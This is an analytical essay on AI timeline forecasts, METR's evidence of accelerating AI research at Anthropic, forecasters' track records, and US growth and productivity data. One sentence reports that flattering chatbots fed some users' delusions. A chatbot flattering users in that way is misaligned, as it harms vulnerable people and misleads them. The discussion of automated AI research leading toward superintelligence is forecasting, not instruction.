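The two sides disagree less about the shape of the change than their slogans suggest. Narayanan's one exception to the "normal" framework is a discontinuity, and he and Kapoor expected AI's role in research to grow gradually, with no single moment when the loop closes. The AI Futures Project also expects no such moment. Its model has no discontinuities, only curves that become very steep, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest, also continuous but not something anyone would want to ski down. So Narayanan's exception, taken literally, leaves out the scenario he is arguing against. The important question is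 whether the steep part lasts months or decades, because firms and governments could adapt over decades.

### The changing dates

*AI 2027* placed the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. The forecasts behind it have since moved later and then earlier again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated what the scenario's dates would become if progress continued at the measured pace, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new estimates for when the automated coder would arrive. The milestones differ, so the rows below don't form a single series.

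| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automation to superintelligence (*AI 2027*) | During 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Coding automation to superintelligence, at 65% of the scenario's pace | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | 50% chance before 2029 |
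| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all the authors | Likely in 2027 |

The forecast moved partly because of data and partly because of judgement. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long AI takes to double the length of coding task it can finish, from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to manage, from one that takes a person three years to one that takes a year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, that second change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland and colleagues were calling the weaknesses of this method "huge", since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder or whether any finite length does.

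### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The November revision is based mainly on an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and going through internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

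METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits Lifland and colleagues' figure that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They reckon this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given it less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026.

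Progress at Anthropic has clearly sped up by most measures, but it is far less clear how much of the speedup comes from a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the tests mostly have clear right answers, so it remains uncertain whether the gain carries over to messier work.

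The acceleration could also have causes other than a feedback loop in which AI does the research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several such explanations for an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. The company might have been catching up after lagging behind, or it might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, bringing forward gains it could not keep repeating. He doubted that a feedback loop was responsible at that point. METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the better alternatives, doesn't explain the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to a new method, reasoning models. METR agrees that factors other than the loop probably played a part in late 2025.

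Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers must take METR's word that it saw none that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. He thinks the report hints that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together.

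Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The faster trend depends on models that Anthropic had not released. This matters for Hanania's argument because an acceleration confined to unreleased models could hardly have affected GDP yet.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for serious acceleration at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it, and calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated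 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. The disagreement isn't surprising, because the central estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold of two.

### Chips, experiments and time

The best objection to the loop is that research requires chips as well as researchers. To find out whether an idea works, a company often has to train a model, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Suppose a project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. Even AI that wrote code instantly would only double the project's speed.

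Believers in the loop answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They call skill at choosing experiments "research taste". In their simplest forecast, Lifland and colleagues extrapolate this skill and get a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Believers also point out that a 1.7-fold increase in the overall pace is a much bigger gain than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity. That seems right, because the overall pace already reflects time spent waiting for chips. If it has risen this much, labour's contribution must have risen more.

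But a bottleneck that allows a doubling may not allow a tenfold increase. In the example above, only the first doubling was available. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected slower growth in training compute to hold progress back, before counting any help from automation. The evidence from Anthropic shows that the bottleneck has not yet stopped AI from speeding up research. It can't show how much more AI can speed up research before the bottleneck stops it, and the dramatic forecasts depend on that.

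The November forecasts look more solid than they are because several methods give similar dates. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs of their model that match a current speed-up of 1.7 times, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods depend heavily on one company's data, so an error in that data would shift several of the dates together. The employees' reports are particularly doubtful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its employees provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

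Outside the laboratory, experiments involve people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the most valuable knowledge often comes from areas such as drug trials and economic policy, where society won't and shouldn't allow rapid experiments. The AI Futures Project again answers that better AI may need less data, and adds that ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day might already contain useful social science. An AI could certainly design a better trial, but it would still take five years to learn whether patients survive for five years. A faster search for promising drugs might still allow many more drugs to be tested at once.

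### When AI can do the whole job

The threshold argument is a second reason, besides the loop, to expect a sudden change, and it does not depend on AI progress accelerating. AI makes workers more productive as long as they still have to do part of the job, but once it can do the whole job, the employer no longer needs them.

A little algebra shows how abrupt this could be. Let AI do a share *s* of the work in a job for almost nothing, so that each unit of output needs only 1 − *s* as much labour. Suppose labour is the only cost and the price falls in line with it. If a 1 percent fall in price makes customers buy about ε percent more, employment relative to its old level is:

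(1 − *s*)^(1 − ε)

When AI does three quarters of the work and ε is 1.5, employment doubles, because the service becomes so much cheaper that customers buy eight times as much. When ε is 0.5, employment halves. When ε is 1, employment doesn't change, even if AI does 99 percent of the work. When AI does all the work, nobody has a job, whatever ε is. So employment in an occupation can hold steady, or even grow, until just before it collapses.

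theahura's September 2026 essay concerns what happens after that point. The usual reassurance is that new technology creates new jobs, and the record is impressive: the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that three in five jobs in 2018 were of a kind unknown in 1940. theahura replies with a small proof by induction. Assume that AI can do everything better than a human, and that it ends up with any job it does better. If AI creates no new jobs, it does all the existing ones. If it does create some, it does those as well, and the argument starts again. A car changed transport without changing how baristas make coffee, but AI is general enough to follow workers into whatever they try next.

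theahura admits one exception. AI can't be human, so people will go on paying for things because a human made them. The essay compares this demand to tourists buying hand-made carvings in Bali, and treats it as a rounding error in the world economy. That looks too quick. People may prefer a human teacher, nurse or judge for reasons that have little to do with authenticity in a souvenir, and such jobs are a large part of any rich economy.

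The assumption that AI will replace people in every job it does better is also questionable. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because her time is worth more in court. If chips are scarce, companies will use AI where it is most profitable and leave other work to people, even work that AI would do better. This protects employment for as long as chips stay scarce, though it doesn't guarantee good wages.

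Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* raises a more basic doubt, that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. If some small part of most jobs remains hard for AI, the collapse in the formula never happens. Even if it does, different jobs would reach 100 percent at different times. A sudden drop in each of a thousand occupations, spread over thirty years, would look like a gradual decline in the national figures. The national figures would drop suddenly only if many occupations reached 100 percent at about the same time. That is the idea behind the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could take over work across many sectors much as a new employee would.

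If the threshold argument is right, healthy employment among people who use AI all day is no evidence that AI is far from replacing them. But jobs made up of only a few routine tasks should then reach the threshold first and lose workers while broader jobs are still safe, and people could check now whether that is happening.

### The growth that insiders expect

Neither argument includes a growth rate, but some current and former employees of the leading AI companies have given one.

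Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the economy might grow by 30 percent a year or more after AI had automated all human labour, including physical work, and robots were building more robots. He expected superintelligence by around the end of the decade and did not predict any of this by 2026. He also acknowledged that regulation and public resistance could hold growth down.

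Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the future he has in mind. He thought "powerful AI", more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks, could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and that the benefits would come in the five to ten years after that. Even on his earliest date, that period would run until at least 2031, so the absence of large effects in 2026 doesn't contradict him, though it might if it lasted until 2031.

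Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, talks about economic doublings, and the three forecasts are easier to compare in those terms. At 10 percent a year an economy doubles in a little over seven years, at 15 percent in five, and at 30 percent in about two years and eight months. For the American economy to double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, it would have to grow by 19 percent a year. One year of slow growth wouldn't refute a forecast of a doubling over several years, but it would raise the growth rate needed in the remaining years.

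These forecasts are better evidence of what insiders believe AI will be able to do than of how fast economies can grow. Insiders have seen unreleased models, but that gives them no special knowledge of planning law or of how long it takes to build a power station. Amodei and Douglas also work for a company that has filed to go public and gains from high expectations. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas argue against expecting double-digit growth even if AI becomes very capable. Aschenbrenner's condition, that AI automates physical as well as mental work, is the most demanding, but it also makes his number the easiest to believe.

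### Can anyone test this view?

The view that the economy will look normal until AI's effects suddenly jump is consistent with every year in which little changes. Critics reasonably complain that this makes it hard to tell apart from a mistaken view.

Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that they filled *AI 2027* with concrete predictions so that people could check them. They first estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and in July they raised the estimate to closer to 75 percent. But most of those predictions concern capability, and Hanania grants that the capability forecasts were correct. For late 2026, the scenario made only mild economic predictions. It predicted that the stock market would rise 30 percent over the year and that the job market for junior programmers would be in turmoil, neither of which requires unusual GDP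 growth.

The loop should visibly speed up research inside AI companies before the jump. METR looked for this speedup and found some. The AI Futures Project's model had predicted less, so evidence can clearly contradict its forecasts. But the companies that supply this evidence decide how much of it the public sees.

The new dates are close enough to provide a useful test, though a limited one. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so its failure to arrive by then wouldn't refute their forecast. Their prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A better test would come after the milestones arrive. If companies had AI that could do all white-collar work and growth still stayed near 2 percent for years, the AI Futures Project would have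 been wrong about the economy even though it was right about the technology, and it could no longer say that the large effects depended on better AI.

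## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most of the dates forecast by the AI Futures Project have not yet arrived, but enough older forecasts can now be checked to test the first half of Hanania's claim, that people who expected rapid improvement in AI have been right. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that only company leaders had tended to be too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months arrives in six to 18 months.

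Todd compares people's numerical forecasts with the outcomes, and for his own forecasts he also checks whether the outcome fell within the range he had given. This shows who expected slower progress than occurred, but unlike the scoring rules of forecasting tournaments, it gives forecasters little credit for admitting uncertainty. He made his formal forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that he joined in August 2025.

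| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
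| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, but still greatly underestimated it. He didn't expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent until 2030. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged steady exponential growth in test scores, where going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. He had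 treated it more like going from 10 to 12.

Even forecasts for a few months ahead quickly went out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists surveyed in April and May expected the 80 percent task length to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year, depending on the group. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

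Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance of AI solving one, or helping substantially, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

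### Were all the forecasters too slow?

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including how fast AI would improve. Three years later, it looked at four AI outcomes that were by then known: three benchmark scores and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had given the gold medal, which AI achieved in July 2025, a 2.3 percent chance. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

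But Todd's "almost everyone" leaves out a group that did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, recruited mostly through the social media posts and newsletter of the website AI Digest, who forecast the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, more than Todd, writing months later, expected by the end of 2026. The result was 40.7 percent. Their forecast was too high on a test of fixing real software bugs (88 percent, against a result of 80.9) and much too low on a hacking test (62 percent, against a result of 82).

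Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores no better than those who expected them later. They did slightly worse, but the difference was too small to mean anything. Evidently, forecasters didn't need to believe that a transformation was near to predict rapid improvement correctly, so Hanania can accept the record on capability without accepting the rest of the AI Futures Project's outlook.

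Forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the median answers don't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, far above the median. It is unfair to say these optimists missed AI's progress just because the average superforecaster did.

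Even the AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (roughly, a month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Seven months later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had more than three times that. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which is the only one of his forecasts he thinks may prove too high.

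The economic response to AI also beat expectations in some ways. Customers have spent more on AI than nearly anyone predicted, and the share of work tasks done with its help was also higher than expected. Yet $100 billion in sales is only about 0.3 percent of an American economy of more than $30 trillion, and some of the money comes from abroad. AI companies' sales could double again and still be hard to see in the growth figures.

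### What Kokotajlo got right in 2021

Kokotajlo's record goes back further than any of these. He published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor praised the essay's technical predictions. Kokotajlo offered its year-by-year story as the most plausible he could manage, and he expected events to diverge from it quickly.

| Entry | What Kokotajlo described | How it turned out |
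|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn text predictors into chatbots | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue repays the cost of training within a year or so | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | About right |
| 2024 | New factories start to ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | AI-powered propaganda becomes widespread | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers make models run for longer, in organised teams, rather than make them bigger | Largely right |
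| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Right |
| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories, each with its own software | Wrong |
| 2026 | World economic growth has not sped up | Right so far |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, grades 35 predictions from Kokotajlo's entries for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 right, nine partly right or unclear, and seven wrong. The share that were right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The evaluator also had the impression that specific technical predictions were more accurate than predictions about society, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated the technology.

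These grades are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, went mostly by intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. One of the predictions the post praises most is that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024, but *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026), an Asterisk interview with Kokotajlo, counts it as a partial miss because some companies did train bigger ones. Readers also disagreed about whether the hype around AI faded in 2024. Nobody disputes the broad sequence Kokotajlo described, of chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and he put them in roughly the right years.

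Kokotajlo sometimes predicted the right outcome but was wrong about how it would happen. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Developers instead trained the models on maths, coding and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, since having a model process video games is expensive and would bring in little money.

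Some of Kokotajlo's dates were wrong too, usually because events came sooner than he predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not 2024, and that AI beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. (Kokotajlo thinks the Diplomacy result overstates the AI's ability, because its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI.) Progress on chip factories, however, was slower than he predicted. The LessWrong evaluator counted seven new plants that opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three looked able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo called that a myth and said he had predicted neither robots nor self-driving cars. One mistake about factories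 isn't conclusive, but sceptics of rapid economic change would expect an error in that direction.

His political predictions did much worse. He had predicted that governments and campaigns would use AI to shape opinion on a huge scale, that companies would automate censorship, and that religious conservatives would build their own internet. He told Collier that he "basically missed this", though he remains unsure how much covert AI propaganda exists, because the people running it don't publish their results. He also pointed out that in 2021 many technology companies were openly using moderation to push public debate to the left. He had expected this trend to continue for another five years, but it stopped.

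### Why trends work better for capability

Cleo Nardo (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Nardo thinks that the people with good records on AI got their "alpha", an investor's term for an edge over the market, by taking certain graphs seriously. Many measures of AI progress grow by about the same factor each year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The successful forecasters extended that line. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two, and most people lower a forecast like that because it sounds like science fiction.

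Forecasters have no trend line to extrapolate for politics. *AI 2027* forecast that China would combine its AI laboratories and computing power by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Lifland and colleagues accept that they were wrong about this. They say their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, though they suspect that they chose a poor measure of it. Aschenbrenner's record is similarly mixed. A two-year review (2026) of his essays, *Situational Awareness*, rates three of his major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

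Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that social effects arise from complex interactions between people and a technology, so nobody can derive them from the technology alone. Many people warned that AI would manipulate elections, which hasn't happened on the scale they feared. Hardly anyone foresaw that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions.

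Nardo groups the economy with politics and culture, but the explanation fits the economy less well. A rich country's output also grows by a similar percentage every year, which makes nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who extended that line from 2021 would have expected roughly the growth rates of 2026. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, across questions that included energy and weapons as well as AI. This rule would have predicted both halves of Hanania's claim, since AI capability has kept improving quickly while the economy has kept growing slowly. The rule can't predict when, or whether, AI will start to change the rate of economic growth.

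Nardo calls the economic effects dormant for now and expects them to start soon. Nardo is predicting a break in a trend, which is the kind of forecast readers have most reason to doubt given Nardo's own argument.

### Forgotten forecasts and early dates

Kokotajlo's essay is famous because so much of it came true. Some of the people who wrote about AI's future in 2021 were bound to look good by 2026, so a fair test of forecasting has to include the forecasts nobody remembers. *2025 in AI predictions* lists some of them. One person expected AI to score 75 percent by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score was 37.2 percent. Another expected that within six months there would be a small model that learned continuously and performed like GPT-4, but none appeared.

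A different selection of forecasts can reverse the verdict. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five settled by September, only the forecast of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad had come true. The failures were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Amodei about programming. Of these four, only Musk's is purely about capability. The others are about what people would do with AI, so the list challenges Hanania less than its score suggests.

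Panels such as LEAP largely avoid the problem of memory because they record everyone's answers before anyone knows the outcome. That makes their results stronger evidence than the success of any single essay. But someone still has to choose the questions. Lifland and colleagues put actual progress at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and say the figure depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. They also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, from their latest comparison.

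Amodei's forecast shows how much the verdict on company leaders' predictions depends on wording. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and that in a year it might be writing essentially all of it. That October he told an interviewer that the first part was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the code that engineers merged across the company, and guessed that the share would reach 90 percent nine to 15 months after the forecast. This fits Todd's rule of thumb. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged it too glib rather than simply wrong.

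Even if Amodei's forecast had been exactly right, engineers would not have become ten times as productive. Redwood Research guessed that their output would less than double, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of low-value code. So a forecast about AI's share of the work can come true even if AI has a much smaller effect on a company's output.

The sweeping forecasts are harder to defend. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. He has another year, but Musk's deadline has passed. Kokotajlo thinks people make too much of such misses, but he told Collier that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected human-level AI by now. Todd's finding that leaders were only a little too optimistic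 fits their specific short-term promises better than their dates for general human-level AI.

Benchmarks are also a doubtful measure of progress. Developers tune their models to do well on the best-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that even tests meant to resemble AI research consist of clean tasks with quick feedback, unlike work on millions of lines of existing code. Hanania's first claim would be shaky if benchmarks were the only evidence for it, but models have also solved problems that had no published answers to train on, and customers pay $100 billion a year for AI because they find it useful. Todd had expected models to be much worse at finding new results than at answering hard questions with known answers, but the mathematics of autumn 2026 showed that the gap was smaller than he thought.

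People who forecast rapid improvement were closer to the truth than those who doubted it, but many of them also underestimated progress. Todd, for example, argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, yet he still expected less progress than occurred.

### Who expected a quiet economy as well?

At least two prominent forecasters predicted both halves of Hanania's claim. In Kokotajlo's entry for 2026, AI assistants provide many lucrative services, investors invest heavily and the stock market booms. Some workers lose their jobs to automation. But the new products haven't accelerated world economic growth, which he wrote was also true of the internet, and the changes resemble many earlier ones. He reminded Collier of this forecast when she asked whether he had overestimated how quickly AI would spread. He thinks he slightly underestimated it, since he had imagined hundreds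 of millions of people talking to chatbots in 2026 and the number is in the billions.

Todd also wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". He reports that most forecasters agreed with him that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. So even among people who took advanced AI very seriously, it was ordinary to expect fast progress with little economic change, though the combination may look puzzling in hindsight.

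Epoch AI cites a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that is close to Hanania's argument. Patel said that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Epoch thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, except on revenue.

Kokotajlo planned to extend his forecast beyond 2026, adding years until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", so its success doesn't make him a supporter of the "normal technology" view. Nor does it show that his forecasts for later years would have been right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much danger they saw by 2100.

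## Growth and productivity so far

Kokotajlo and Todd expected the economy of 2026 to look much as it had before, and over the past year it has, although the latest quarter was strong. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent between July and September 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months, and the annual rate shows how much it would grow if that pace lasted a whole year. Annual growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

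Quarterly growth figures vary widely. Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the economy grew at a 4 percent rate in the second quarter of 2025 and at 0.2 percent in the fourth. The BEA also revises its figures. It raised the latest quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, and the quarter before from the 1.5 percent reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 2.2 percent. Over the last four quarters, with annualized rates of 0.2, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.3 percent, the economy grew about 2.2 percent. Even if growth stayed at 4.3 percent, it would be a little below its rate in the broadband boom and less than half the 10 percent that would count as transformative.

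*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that the economy grew by around 2.5 percent a year for three years while employment hardly grew. Nearly all of that growth must therefore have come from productivity, a change that GDP growth alone doesn't show.

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the whole year, nonfarm productivity rose 2.1 percent, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The yearly figure is the better guide. A year earlier, the BLS had announced a quarterly rate of 4.9 percent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), though productivity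 had risen only 1.9 percent over the year. The BLS will probably revise the 3.6 percent figure upwards, because it was published before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP.

For longer comparisons, Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, gives average yearly growth rates for the business sector:

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
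|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 (the computer boom) | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Output per hour has grown about one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than in the preceding period, which includes the financial crisis, the slow 2010s and the pandemic. Over three and a half years, that adds up to roughly 3.5 percent more output per hour than the earlier rate would have produced. This is a clear improvement, but productivity grew faster during the computer boom, which lasted nine years.

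Comparing the United States with Europe could help isolate AI's effect, because European firms can buy the same models. But American productivity was growing faster than Europe's long before ChatGPT, so a gap between them today is weak evidence of AI's effect. The evidence would be better if the gap widened as American firms used AI more intensively than European ones.

### What the data centres add

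AI can raise GDP through spending on data centres and chips as well as by making its users more productive. The spending adds less than its size suggests, because of how statisticians add up GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $80 million goes on servers from Taiwan and $20 million on American builders. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $80 million, and GDP rises by $20 million. Statisticians subtract the servers because the investment figure includes them and Americans didn't make them. News reports that imports "weighed on growth" can wrongly suggest that buying the servers made the American economy smaller.

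Rainey reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent annual rate and spending on software at 9.6 percent. Using the revised data, Menzie Chinn finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly American labour, so the whole buildout probably still added to growth.

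Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, use a wider set of categories. Leaving aside a small adjustment for compounding, they calculate what each one contributes to annual growth as:

contribution = share of GDP × quarterly growth × 4

One estimate of AI's contribution to GDP growth adds up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. Each category's contribution depends on its size and growth rate, so a category worth 1 percent of GDP that grows by 8 percent in a quarter adds about a third of a percentage point to annualised growth. From 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, these categories contributed meaningfully to growth, though the total varied considerably with imports. The method can't separate AI from everything else in a category. It counts payroll software and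 a factory's new power supply, and it leaves out the networking equipment inside data centres.

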